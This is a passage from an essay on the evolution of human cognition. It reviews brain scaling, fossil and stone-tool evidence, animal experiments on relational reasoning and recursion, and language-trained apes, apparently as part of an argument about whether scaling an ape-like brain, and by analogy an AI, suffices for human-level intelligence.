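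Another reply is that the high counts are correct, but the neurons are less densely packed. Mortensen and colleagues found fewer neurons per cubic centimetre in pilot whales than in humans, so the whales have more neurons only because their brains are bigger. Signals take longer to travel between neurons that are further apart, so the same number of neurons may achieve less. This is reasonable, but it means that ability depends on speed as well as the number of neurons.

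Correcting for body size is a weaker defence. Pilot whales have more neurons than expected for their weight, though not by as much as humans, but harbour porpoises exceed the expected number by about as much as humans do. Herculano-Houzel could also hardly use this defence, since she thinks such comparisons should leave out body size.

The whale objection is also incomplete, because nobody knows what pilot whales can do. Researchers have studied captive bottlenose dolphins extensively but have hardly tested other whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also cite evidence that neurons in the minke whale's cortex have shorter and less branched input fibres than those in a giraffe's, so each may receive less information. If the high counts are right, the number of cortical neurons is probably a poor measure of ability across mammals. It could still be a good measure among primates, whose brains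 are much more alike, and the argument from apes to AI relies only on comparisons among primates.

Even among primates, achievements are not proportional to the number of cortical neurons. Baboons have about 2.9 billion, gorillas about 9 billion and humans about 16 billion. Gorillas have about three times as many as baboons, and humans have less than twice as many as gorillas, yet only humans farm or write. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, or that there may be a threshold. Either would fit these figures, but so would a change in the human lineage that had little to do with the number of neurons.

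### Where humans depart from the trend

A brain can have the usual number of neurons for its size and still be unusually large for its body. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) found that, across about 1,500 mammal species, the relation between brain and body size is curved even on logarithmic scales, so brain size rises more and more slowly as mammals get bigger. Relative to this curve, brain size on the branch of the family tree leading to humans changed an estimated 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals.

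That rate is extreme but not unique. In the same analysis, the branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, has a rate about 21 times the background. A high rate means that relative brain size changed rapidly and does not imply a new mental ability. The increase in human brain size also continued an older primate trend. Over some 55 million years, brains grew on more than 80% of the branches of the primate tree, while bodies grew on fewer than 65%.

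*The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result by a different method. It fits straight lines to brain size against body size, on logarithmic scales, for living and extinct mammals, letting the slope differ between groups. Among great apes the slope is 0.23, so a species with twice the body mass would have a brain only 17% larger. Among hominins the slope is 1.10, so the brain would more than double. Hominin species also vary over six times as much as great apes in brain size, but only about one and a half times as much in body size.

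The two studies disagree about mammals in general, since Venditti and colleagues need only one curve where Smaers and colleagues use thirty lines. They agree that hominin brains grew out of proportion to hominin bodies. Humans therefore don't simply have the brain of a larger-bodied ape, but they could still have an enlarged ape brain. Smaers and colleagues also warn that changes in relative brain size often come from changes in body size and don't always reflect cognition.

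A change in the proportions of the brain itself would be a better sign of a new design. The usual candidate is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. Herculano-Houzel's group counted about 1.3 billion neurons there, around 8% of those in the human cortex, and reported a similar share in other primates. Donahue and colleagues (2018) measured volume instead, and found that the prefrontal region's share of the cortex's grey matter is about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Its share of the white matter, which consists mostly of long fibres, is 1.7 times as large. Researchers disagree about where the region begins, which affects all these figures. The results are compatible if humans have the usual proportion of prefrontal neurons but more wiring between them and the rest of the brain.

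Human brains also develop more slowly. A newborn human's brain is a little under 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% for a chimpanzee's. Miller and colleagues (2012) found that the fatty insulation that speeds up signals along nerve fibres is complete in the chimpanzee cortex at about sexual maturity, but keeps forming in humans into the late twenties. Much of the human brain's wiring therefore takes shape while a child is learning from other people. This could matter as much as the brain's final size, but the effects are hard to separate because humans have both slow development and large brains.

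A delay very early in development can also make a brain larger. Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues (2021) grew small pieces of brain tissue from human, chimpanzee and gorilla cells. The human cells that give rise to neurons kept multiplying for a few days longer than the ape cells before they began to specialise. Such cells can double in number with each round of division, so fewer than two extra rounds could in principle triple the number of neurons.

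Some of the genes involved are found only in humans and their extinct relatives. ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago from a partial copy of an older gene, and it increases the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. When Heide and colleagues (2020) put it into marmoset fetuses, the cortex became larger and more folded. The NOTCH2NL genes, also partial copies, make precursor cells turn into neurons later, so more of these cells build up first. People who are missing the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have unusually large ones, though other genes there may contribute.

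Both examples fit the view that humans have an enlarged primate brain, because the new genes mostly increase the number of cells. Another human gene, SRGAP2C, seems to change the wiring. In mice, it makes the connections between neurons mature more slowly and become more numerous. Penn and colleagues think evolution gave humans a new ability to reason about relations, and they could point to changes like this. But nobody has yet traced such an ability to a particular gene or circuit.

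### Brain growth and stone tools

If brain size caused hominins' new abilities, larger brains should have appeared before those abilities, but not long before. Fossil skulls show brain volume, and stone tools are the best evidence of what hominins could do. Paige and Perreault (2024) measured the complexity of stone tools from the last 3.3 million years by counting the different steps needed to make them. For comparison, they looked at tools made by living primates and at stone flakes produced in experiments by untrained people or by random blows. None of these took more than six steps.

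| Period | Typical hominin brain volume | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | About 400–800 cm³ | 1–6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | About 550–1,200 cm³ | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | Mostly 1,100–1,500 cm³ | 5–18 |

Hominin brains had more than doubled in size before toolmaking went far beyond what an untrained person can manage. Perhaps three-quarters of the growth from australopith to modern size had happened by 600,000 years ago. Püschel and colleagues (2024) found that relative brain size rose steadily within hominin species and did not jump when a new species appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, takes this long growth as a sign that extra brainpower kept being useful, but the tools from most of that period show little sign of a benefit.

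Wood, hides and speech rarely leave a trace, so early hominins may have been more capable than their stone tools suggest. Missing evidence is a weaker explanation for the mismatch between brain size and technology in the last 300,000 years. Skulls of that age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco held brains as large as those of people today. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, but no increase in brain size accounts for either. The Moroccan brains were, however, longer and lower than modern ones. The rounder modern shape developed gradually and was complete some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This change may reflect some reorganisation of the brain, though researchers do not know what effect it had on thinking.

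Neanderthals, who had modern-sized brains, shaped stone cores in advance so that they could strike off flakes of a chosen form, and fixed points to handles with birch tar. Their toolmaking was well above Paige and Perreault's baseline, as one would expect if brain size mattered. They never farmed or built cities, but neither did modern humans for most of the time the two species overlapped, and Neanderthals may have died out before they had the chance. Skull volume is also an uncertain guide to the number of neurons. Of the five women in the study that Goriely discusses, the one with the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons, and the one with the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion.

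*Homo naledi*, known from a cave in South Africa, had a brain of only 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. It was alive between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, when early modern humans already existed, so hominins could survive without a large brain until quite recently. The species would be a good test of how much brain size matters, but nobody has securely linked stone tools to it. Its discoverers say that it buried its dead, which would be remarkable for such a small brain, but many archaeologists reject their evidence. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's and probably made the simple stone flakes found with its remains, so basic stoneworking did not require a large brain.

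This record rules out the simplest account, in which a brain of a certain size produces farming and writing as soon as it evolves. A large brain may still have been necessary. Brain size may even have crossed a threshold around 600,000 years ago, if later advances took hundreds of thousands of years to build up through cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to the techniques of the last. But on that account, an individual with a modern-sized brain and nobody to learn from would achieve very little, and brain size explains the ability to take part in cumulative culture better than it explains what that culture produced.

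## Reasoning about relations

Skulls and stone tools reveal little about which new ways of thinking, if any, humans evolved. The most detailed proposal comes from Penn and colleagues, who think only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. The most common test of this ability is a poor one, and several animals have now passed it.

### Roles and appearances

Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The two pairs look nothing alike, but they match because each consists of an occupant and its home. Penn and colleagues accept that animals can recognise things that look or sound alike and can learn many relations they perceive, such as one object being above another. But they believe only humans also think about the role a thing plays separately from the thing itself, which lets people compare relations whose members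 have nothing visible in common.

A monkey might recognise a mother by her sex and by how she behaves towards an infant. A person can also work out that a grandmother is the mother of a parent, regardless of what the three people look like. Penn and colleagues think this kind of reasoning is necessary, though not sufficient, for language, abstract causal reasoning and theory of mind (predicting what others will do by attributing knowledge, beliefs and aims to them).

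They define the ability by comparing human thought to a physical symbol system, a concept that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1970s. Such a system combines separate symbols into larger structures and changes those structures by rules that depend only on how the symbols are arranged. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same symbols, but the order determines who loves whom. Because the system keeps roles separate from what fills them, it can apply one rule to any content. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, and the same rule works for "older than" and "heavier than". The system can also apply a rule to its own output, which is called recursion.

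Ordinary computer programs work like this. Penn and colleagues say that human thought comes much closer to it than animal thought does, but they do not say that the brain works this way. They accept that animals combine ideas too. A baboon that can think of one animal as dominant over another can probably also think of the reverse. But Penn and colleagues believe that the baboon's grasp of dominance depends on things it can observe, such as age, sex and who wins fights.

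Their doubts about brain size come partly from LISA, a neural network model that Holyoak built with the psychologist John Hummel. LISA links roles to their fillers by timing. To represent "John loves Mary", the units for "lover" are active at the same moments as the units for John, and the units for "loved" at the same moments as those for Mary. Getting a network to do this was hard and required an extra system on top of a simpler one, so Penn and colleagues infer that the ability probably did not arise just because brains got bigger. This is weak evidence, since evolution or learning may easily produce what a designer finds hard to build, and they call LISA rudimentary.

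### Matching one pair to another

The usual test is relational match-to-sample. The animal sees a sample card with two identical shapes, such as two circles (AA), and then chooses between a card with two squares (BB) and a card with a triangle and a cross (CD). The correct choice is BB, because its two shapes match each other, as the sample's do. When the sample shows two different shapes (EF), the correct choice is another unlike pair (GH), not a matching one (JJ). No shape on the sample appears on the other cards, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same shape again.

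Many researchers have treated this task as a simple analogy. It seems to require the animal to judge whether the shapes on each card are the same and then to compare those judgements. Penn and colleagues object that an animal could pass by noticing only how varied each card is. Wasserman and another psychologist, Michael Young, had measured this variety with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

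*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of items on the card that are of kind *i*. Two identical shapes give an entropy of 0, while two different shapes give an entropy of 1 because each has a share of one half.

| Items on the card | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Any number, all identical | 0 |
| 16, of which one is different | 0.34 |
| 2, both different | 1 |
| 4, all different | 2 |
| 16, all different | 4 |

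An animal that always picked the card whose entropy was closest to the sample's would choose BB for AA and GH for EF. It could do this without a concept of sameness, just as a person could match photographs by brightness without noticing what was in them.

If animals judge sameness by entropy, they should find the task harder with fewer items. Joël Fagot and colleagues (2001) trained two baboons and two people with cards of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the number of icons to two, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were identical, but fell to chance when they were different. Entropy explains this result. Two identical icons still score 0, but two different icons score only 1, compared with 4 for 16 different icons, so they are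 harder to tell from identical ones. Most people, however, call a card "different" if even one of 16 icons is odd.

This explanation fits some animals less well. In a commentary on the 2008 article, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming described rhesus monkeys that had learned to tell six items that were all the same from six that were all different. The monkeys did no worse when the number of items fell to two, and they did equally well with identical and different pairs. Yet none passed relational match-to-sample, even after thousands of trials. Thompson and Flemming asked why the monkeys failed if the task required only comparing how varied the cards were.

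Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's triumph*, replied that matching pairs might take more processing capacity, or a finer sensitivity to variety, than judging one pair. Either is possible. But if fine sensitivity can explain every success and coarse sensitivity every failure, the task cannot show whether an animal understands sameness. Penn and colleagues accept this. An animal's success on pairs therefore does little to refute their theory, and failure does little to support it.

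### Which animals pass

For some years it looked as if only apes that had learned symbols could pass. Thompson and two colleagues (1997) tested five chimpanzees with pairs of objects. The four that had already learned to use numerals, or tokens for "same" and "different", all passed. The fifth had no such training and failed. Tokens may simplify the problem. If a chimpanzee thinks of AA and BB by the token for "same", and of CD by the token for "different", it only has to match one token with another. Penn and colleagues suggest instead that training with tokens teaches apes to pay attention to small differences in variety.

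Words help children in a similar way. Three-year-olds choose at random in this kind of task, but they do far better if the experimenter gives the pairs a name such as "double". According to *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024), children younger than about four succeed only when they have a label for the relation. Older children succeed without one, presumably because they have already learned the words.

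Apes can match relations without symbols, however. One chimpanzee's failure was weak evidence that they couldn't, and in 2003 Jennifer Vonk reported that a gorilla and three orangutans had passed a difficult two-item version of the task without any symbol training. Monkeys have since passed too. Fagot's group got some baboons to match pairs after long training, and *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011), a study of five capuchins, reported the first evidence of relational matching in a monkey from the Americas.

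The most surprising success came from two hooded crows in Moscow. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) first taught the birds only to choose the card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number of items. They then tested the crows with cards showing pairs of shapes. In each session of 48 trials, 36 included a card identical to the sample, and 12 could be solved only by matching the relation between the shapes. On those 12, the crow got a mealworm whichever card it chose, so the rewards could not teach it the answer. A screen hid the experimenter from the bird.

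The crows took three such tests, for size, shape and colour. Across the first sessions of each, when the problem was new, one crow chose correctly on 27 of its 36 relational trials and the other on 29. A guessing bird would get 27 or more right about once in 500 attempts. Together the crows averaged 78%, slightly better than their 73% when an identical card was available. Over all eight sessions, their relational scores were about 69% and 75%.

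Smirnova and colleagues concluded that relational reasoning is not uniquely human. Their experiment shows that an animal can pass the test without being trained on it, but the crows could have made the same choices by comparing how varied the shapes on each card were. They had learned to pick the card most like the sample, and when none of the shapes matched, a similar amount of variety may have been the only likeness left. Smirnova and colleagues also warn against assuming that crows solve the problem as humans do.

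*On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) objected that newborn babies show no sign of relational reasoning either, and that nobody knows which experiences lead to it. Animals might do better if they had those experiences. Penn and colleagues answered that the most intensively trained animals still fall far short of an ordinary person. That seems right, but the crow study, which Wasserman co-wrote years later, shows that the right preparation can matter a good deal. The crows had only learned to match identical things, and this was enough for them to succeed at a task that rhesus monkeys still failed after thousands of trials.

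### Tests that involve roles

The two shapes in a matching pair have the same role, since each is the same as the other. In most real analogies the roles differ, as when a key opens a padlock. If an animal solved such analogies, that would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

The only candidate that Penn and colleagues found was Sarah, a chimpanzee that had learned to use plastic tokens as words. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could judge whether a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody had repeated the result, with Sarah or any other animal, and she already knew the objects well. She had also seemed to solve analogies between geometric figures, but when researchers tested this more carefully in 2001, they found that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, which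 a person would see as different.

Experiments with scale models had similar results. Valerie Kuhlmeier and Sarah Boysen let seven chimpanzees watch an experimenter hide a miniature drink can in a one-seventh scale model of a room or outdoor enclosure. The chimpanzees then looked for a real can in the full-sized space. Six did better than chance when each hiding place had a miniature that looked like it, but only two did when all the hiding places looked the same and the chimpanzees had to rely on position. Because the four positions never changed, even those two may have just learned which place in the model went with which place in the enclosure. Children can use such models systematically by the age of five.

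Baboons also seem to learn "same" separately for each kind of problem. Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair (2001) taught baboons to judge whether two objects were identical, and also to sort objects into food and non-food. The baboons then had to treat any two foods, or any two non-foods, as "the same". They needed 14,576 more trials on average before they were right 80% of the time with new pairs. A person who understood the first two tasks would need only a short explanation.

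Some transfer does happen, even from one sense to another. *Chimpanzees process structural isomorphisms across sensory modalities* (Ravignani and Sonnweber, 2017) reports on chimpanzees that had learned to choose symmetrical patterns on a touchscreen. They were slower to choose them when they heard an asymmetrical series of sounds, though nobody had trained them to connect the sounds with the patterns. This is evidence against the idea that an animal's grasp of a pattern is tied to one sense. But the effect was only a delay in responding, and symmetry is still something an animal can see or hear.

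### Weighing evidence

A more serious challenge to the theory comes from research on whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. For *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues hid food in boxes at the Ngamba Island sanctuary. A chimpanzee got a clue about one box and chose, then got a clue about the other box and could choose again. Seeing the food through a window was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle when the experimenter shook the box was a weak one. The chimpanzees were much more likely to switch when the second clue was stronger.

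An animal could do that by going wherever it sees food, so the researchers added three more experiments, which Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes. In one, the experimenter presented three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with no clue, then removed the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzee could choose. The chimpanzees consistently picked the box with the weak clue, so they had not ignored the weak evidence. In another, they switched more often after hearing two different weak clues for a box, a rattle and then the sound of food dropping in, than after hearing the same rattle twice.

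In the last experiment, the new clue undermined the old one. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter showed it a stone from inside, which could have made the noise. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a similar experiment with 22 chimpanzees and a control in which the experimenter revealed a leaf instead. A leaf could not have made the rattle, so the chimpanzees still had reason to trust the first clue. They switched boxes significantly more often after seeing the stone than after seeing the leaf. The abstract reports the same effect for a visual clue, when chimpanzees saw what looked like food through blurry glass and then discovered a picture of an apple stuck to a screen.

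A chimpanzee could handle the earlier experiments by keeping a rough level of confidence for each box and choosing the highest. The stone requires more, because the animal has to connect it with the noise it heard before. Penn and colleagues wrote in 2008 that animals appear unable to reason explicitly about causes "in a diagnostic manner", working back from effects to their causes. The chimpanzees seem to have done something very like that. Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that the chimpanzees consciously weighed the evidence, meaning that they thought about their own reasons. Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the animals have "a rather complex awareness", but he left open what form their thoughts take (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*).

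These results count against the part of the theory that concerns causes. They are less informative about analogy, because the food, the stone and the noise all belonged to one familiar situation. The chimpanzees did not have to notice that two situations with different contents had the same structure.

### What is left of the claim

If relational match-to-sample is a fair test of the ability to match one relation to another, the claim that only humans have this ability is false. Penn and colleagues argue that the test is not fair, but then the claim needs better evidence than animals' failures on it. Cantlon and Piantadosi think relational reasoning itself probably does not separate humans from other species. In their view, humans are better at it partly because words package relations into simpler units and partly because humans can handle more information at once.

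The psychologist Graeme Halford and two colleagues, who largely agreed with the 2008 article, suggested another way to test whether animals represent roles. Primates that have solved hundreds of problems with two objects, one of which hides food, learn to solve new ones very quickly. If such an animal finds nothing under one object, it goes straight to the other on the next trial. Halford and his colleagues proposed that it has learned a relation with a "rewarded" and an "unrewarded" slot, and puts each new object into one of them. A simpler rule, to stay after a win and switch after a loss, would work equally well here, but they thought researchers could extend the method to problems where that rule would not work as well.

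Penn and colleagues proposed harder tests in their reply. In one, a dolphin that has learned to copy actions watches a trainer put a ball in a basket. The dolphin has a small basket, a larger box and a ball too big to fit in either. To do the same thing as the trainer, it must put its basket in the box, using the basket as the trainer used the ball. In another test, an animal watches someone open a puzzle box by pressing three buttons in a certain order, and must then open a second box by pulling three bolts in the same order. One success could be luck, so the animal would have to succeed across many such problems.

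None of the animal experiments described here required anything so demanding, so the original claim has to be narrowed. Humans readily match the roles in one situation to the roles in another that looks different, they do so in almost every area of life, and there is no good evidence that any other living animal does. This would be a difference in kind between what the two minds can do, but it does not show that the human brain contains a new mechanism, because three-year-olds already have human brains and still need a word to match two pairs of shapes.

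## Language, recursion and mental symbols

If a three-year-old needs a word to match two pairs of shapes, language may explain much of the difference between human and ape thought, but language itself then needs an explanation. The best-known proposal is *The Faculty of Language* (Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch, 2002), which suggests that humans share most of what language requires with other animals and that only recursion is new. If recursion needed a new mechanism, enlarging an ape's brain would not have been enough to produce language.

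### Recursion as the human part of language

Hauser and colleagues divided the ability to use language into a broad part and a narrow part. The broad part includes the control of speech or signing and the concepts that words express. The narrow part builds sentences and connects them to sound and meaning. They proposed that the narrow part consists only of recursion, which applies an operation to its own output.

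A speaker can turn "Tom left" into "Ann says that Tom left", and that into "Ben doubts that Ann says that Tom left". Anyone can extend any sentence this way, so there is no longest sentence. Hauser and colleagues compare this with counting, where adding one to a number always gives another number.

Apes seem to lack the grasp of counting that children develop. Chimpanzees have learned to match the numerals up to nine with quantities, but it took them thousands of trials, and each new numeral took as long as the one before. Children learn "one", "two" and "three" slowly, then at about three and a half they grasp how counting works and quickly learn the rest. However, the teaching differed, because children usually learn to recite the list before they know what the words mean, while the chimpanzees learned the numerals one at a time.

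The claim that only recursion is new was tentative, and some of the evidence in the same article counts against it. Apes hardly imitate sounds at all, and a school leaver may know 60,000 words, most of which can refer to things that are not present. Hauser and colleagues acknowledged that these differences might also reflect new human abilities. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) objected that people use recursion in vision too, so it cannot be the only development that gave humans language. For example, someone may see dots grouped into pairs, the pairs into rows and the rows into a block. Hauser and colleagues had allowed for this by suggesting that recursion might have evolved for navigation, number or social relationships before humans used it for language.

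Evidence from sentences nested inside other sentences does not fit the idea well. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that people struggle with two levels of nesting, as in "The nurse the boy the dog bit called came". Some linguists also think that certain languages never put one sentence inside another.

Chomsky and others now usually use "recursion" to mean something simpler, an operation called Merge. Merge joins two elements into a new unit, which it can then join to something else. To build "Anna ate soup", it joins "ate" and "soup", then joins "Anna" to the result, giving {Anna, {ate, soup}}. On this view, even a three-word sentence is recursive. The way Merge groups words can change the meaning of a phrase even when the word order stays the same. A "small dog owner" is a small person if the grouping is {small, {dog, owner}}, but someone who owns a small dog if it is {{small, dog}, owner}.

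### Did Merge need only one mutation?

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Chomsky argued that Merge probably appeared suddenly. An operation either joins two elements or it does not, and once it can apply to its own output, it can repeat indefinitely. There seems to be no halfway stage for natural selection to improve, so a small genetic change in one person might have been enough. Nobody else would have had the ability, but Berwick and Chomsky think Merge was useful for private thought before anyone used it to communicate.

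Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx (2019) replied that an operation that is simple to describe may still depend on many parts of the brain that evolved separately. They also distinguished two forms of Merge. One joins separate elements, while the other takes an element from inside a structure and joins it again at the edge, as when "what" moves to the front of "What did Anna eat?" An ancestor could have had the first form without the second, and an even earlier one might have been able to join two words but not to join the result to a third.

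Population genetics also gives reason to doubt that a single mutation produced language. Helpful mutations usually die out by chance while only a few individuals carry them. If carriers have 1% more surviving children than others, a new mutation has about a 2% chance of eventually spreading to everyone. With an advantage of 10%, the chance is about 18%. A single mutation that produced language would therefore have been unusually likely to spread, but mutations with such large benefits are extremely rare. Bart de Boer and colleagues (2020) took both facts into account and found that language more likely arose through several mutations of moderate benefit.

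This shows only that evolutionary theory gives no independent reason to believe language arose at once. It does not show that language evolved gradually. Merge could also be a new mechanism even if it required many mutations to evolve.

### Nested brackets

The first experiment on recursion in monkeys used two sets of syllables, A and B. Tamarins learned a rule about which syllables could follow one another, but not a rule that required the same number of As and Bs, as in AABB. Human adults learned the second rule quickly. That rule is a weak test of nesting because a listener can recognise AABB just by counting, whereas understanding a nested sentence such as "The cat the dog chased ran" requires matching "dog" with "chased" and "cat" with "ran". *On recursion*, a later defence of the 2002 proposal, accepts that the tamarin experiment tested computational power, not recursion.

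Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, used brackets, which come in visible pairs. Four brackets appeared in random places on a touchscreen, and participants had to touch them in the right order. They all learned two lists, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The experimenters then showed the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], together for the first time and accepted any order, so feedback could not teach the answer.

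Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, such as ( [ ] ), and two are crossed, such as ( [ ) ]. Someone who had learned only that opening brackets come before closing ones would produce both types equally often. The participants included adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous people in Bolivia, who did the task with cards. Liao, Brecht and colleagues later gave the same test to two carrion crows (*Recursive sequence generation in crows*, 2022).

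| Group | Number tested | Nested answers | Crossed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 10 | 93% | At most 7% |
| Tsimane' adults | 37 | 63% | 22% |
| US children aged 3 to 5 | 50 | 43% | 17% |
| Rhesus monkeys, first test | 3 | 26% | 28% |
| Rhesus monkeys, after two more lists | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| Carrion crows | 2 | 38% | 18% |
| Guessing | | 8% | 8% |

At first the monkeys gave nested and crossed answers about equally often, so they had probably learned only which brackets came early and which came late. After learning two more lists, which took about 1,800 trials each, two of the three clearly preferred nested answers to crossed ones, while the third mostly completed one pair before starting the other. But the group's share of nested answers did not rise. The preference appeared because the monkeys gave fewer crossed answers.

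The crows preferred nested answers from the first test, though they too may have produced them without understanding nesting. Arnaud Rey, a psychologist in France, told Scientific American that simple associations could still explain the result. During training, opening brackets came early, and "]" always came straight after "[". Given the two inner pairs, a crow might peck "(" and "[" first because both are opening brackets, then "]" because it learned that "]" follows "[". That leaves only ")", which makes the answer nested.

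Ferrigno and colleagues partly addressed this in a further test, which gave the monkeys thirty lists of new brackets so that they could not have already learned links between them. On the first trials with each list, when any order earned a reward, one monkey gave 34 nested answers and 16 crossed ones. The other two showed no preference. However, even the successful monkey needed to match only one pair. With two pairs, an animal can touch both opening brackets and then the partner of the last one it touched, which leaves only one bracket to choose.

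Longer lists are harder to solve this way. Liao and colleagues therefore trained the crows on lists of three pairs, such as { [ ] }, and tested them on new combinations. The crows gave nested orders in 43% of their answers, although only six of the 720 possible orders are nested. The figure was 65% when each pair kept its trained position (outer, middle or inner) and 31% when two of the pairs had previously held the same position.

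Liao and colleagues consider the 31% compelling evidence of recursion, because trained positions alone could not determine the order. But a bird that remembered only positions would still nest half of these lists, since it would only have to guess which of two closing brackets came first. The crows' success rate was about half their rate on lists where positions did determine the order. Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on position does not explain the birds' choices, so position probably isn't the whole explanation, but it may account for much of their performance.

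The crows had already practised with three pairs, so a better test would be to train an animal on two pairs and see whether it can nest three. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, 2025) found that human adults could extend the rule to lists longer than any they had practised, though many made mistakes. The researchers know of only one monkey tested this way, and it had some success.

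People do not find nesting especially natural in this kind of task. In the 2025 study, adults learning a nested order needed more training than a separate group learning a crossed one. Baboons may differ. According to *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar*, they learned a mirror-image order, such as ABCCBA, but much more slowly than humans.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that no other animal can produce a nested sequence. They are much weaker evidence about grammar, because brackets have no meaning. In "The cat the dog chased ran", the inner clause identifies the cat, whereas an inner pair of brackets adds no information about the outer pair.

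### An inner language of symbols

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks researchers have focused too narrowly on language when explaining how human cognition differs from that of other animals. In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022) propose that humans have several inner languages, for mathematics, music, shapes and other subjects. Each has a small set of symbols that people combine recursively into short mental programs. The researchers compare these inner languages to computer languages and think they rely on brain circuits outside the classical language areas.

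The purpose of such a program is compression. Suppose sixteen lights flash one after another, alternating between red and green. Someone could memorise all sixteen colours, or just "red, green, eight times". An irregular series of the same length has no such short description. If people store the shortest description they can find, the difficulty of remembering a series should depend more on the length of that description than on the length of the series.

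Experiments with humans support this. In *The language of geometry*, people watched a series of positions light up on an octagon and tried to predict the next one. French adults, preschoolers and adults of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with little schooling, all used symmetry and rotation. Their mistakes suggested that they were combining these simple patterns into larger ones and looking for the simplest description.

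A square also has a short description: draw a line, turn 90 degrees, and do this four times. An irregular four-sided figure needs a separate length and angle for each step. Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues (2021) used this difference to compare humans with baboons. Each participant saw six four-sided shapes of varying size and orientation and had to find the odd one out. The experimenters always made the odd shape by moving one corner of the standard shape by the same amount. People found it much more easily when the shapes had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. This was true of French adults and kindergarten children, and of Himba adults in Namibia who had no schooling.

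The baboons understood the task, since they could pick out an apple among slices of watermelon. But The New York Times reports that their performance collapsed when they saw polygons. Training helped, but they never did better with regular shapes than with irregular ones. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the results striking but said any claim about human uniqueness would have to wait for tests on apes.

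In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer and colleagues reported that two carrion crows could also pick the odd one out of six four-sided shapes, and did better when the shapes were regular. So humans are not the only animals sensitive to geometric regularity. The crows may have been responding to symmetry or right angles without any mental program. If so, the human advantage with squares may not require one either.

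Artificial networks complicate the interpretation further. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues found that a standard image-recognition network made errors like the baboons', while only a model with built-in geometric symbols matched the humans. But Declan Campbell and colleagues (2024) found a more human-like pattern in larger networks that had trained on many more images and had no built-in geometric symbols. The behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence for a special symbolic mechanism. The result does not show that a larger baboon brain would see squares as people do, because the networks learned from pictures that humans chose and often filled with regular objects.

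Evidence beyond this one experiment supports the inner-language hypothesis, and the hypothesis explains why human abilities extend well past speech. But a crow that prefers a square to an irregular shape is far from using grammar, which would also require it to combine symbols into new programs and use those programs as parts of larger ones.

### What language-trained apes learned

Some researchers have tried to teach apes a human language to see what they could do with it. In the 1950s a home-raised chimpanzee called Viki learned only about four spoken words, partly because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. In later projects, apes learned a hundred or more hand signs or keyboard symbols.

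Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee that the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his students taught to sign in the 1970s, produced more than 19,000 combinations of signs. At first Terrace thought some of them might be sentences. But the average length of Nim's utterances stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs, while the sentences of children learning to talk or sign grow steadily longer. Nim's longest utterance, of sixteen signs, mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Videos also showed that he often copied what his teachers had just signed.

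Nim's shorter combinations were not much like early grammar either. A child who has learned how "a" and "the" work will use many nouns with both. The linguist Charles Yang (2013) calculated how varied a speaker's combinations should be if a rule allows the words to combine freely. Young children's combinations were as varied as this predicts, but Nim's were less varied, which suggests that he had memorised many of them.

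Kanzi, a bonobo, did considerably better at understanding. He picked up his first keyboard symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) later gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to guess from habit. In most trials he could not see the speaker. He carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. He could often tell a request to put one thing in another from the reverse, so he was paying some attention to word order.

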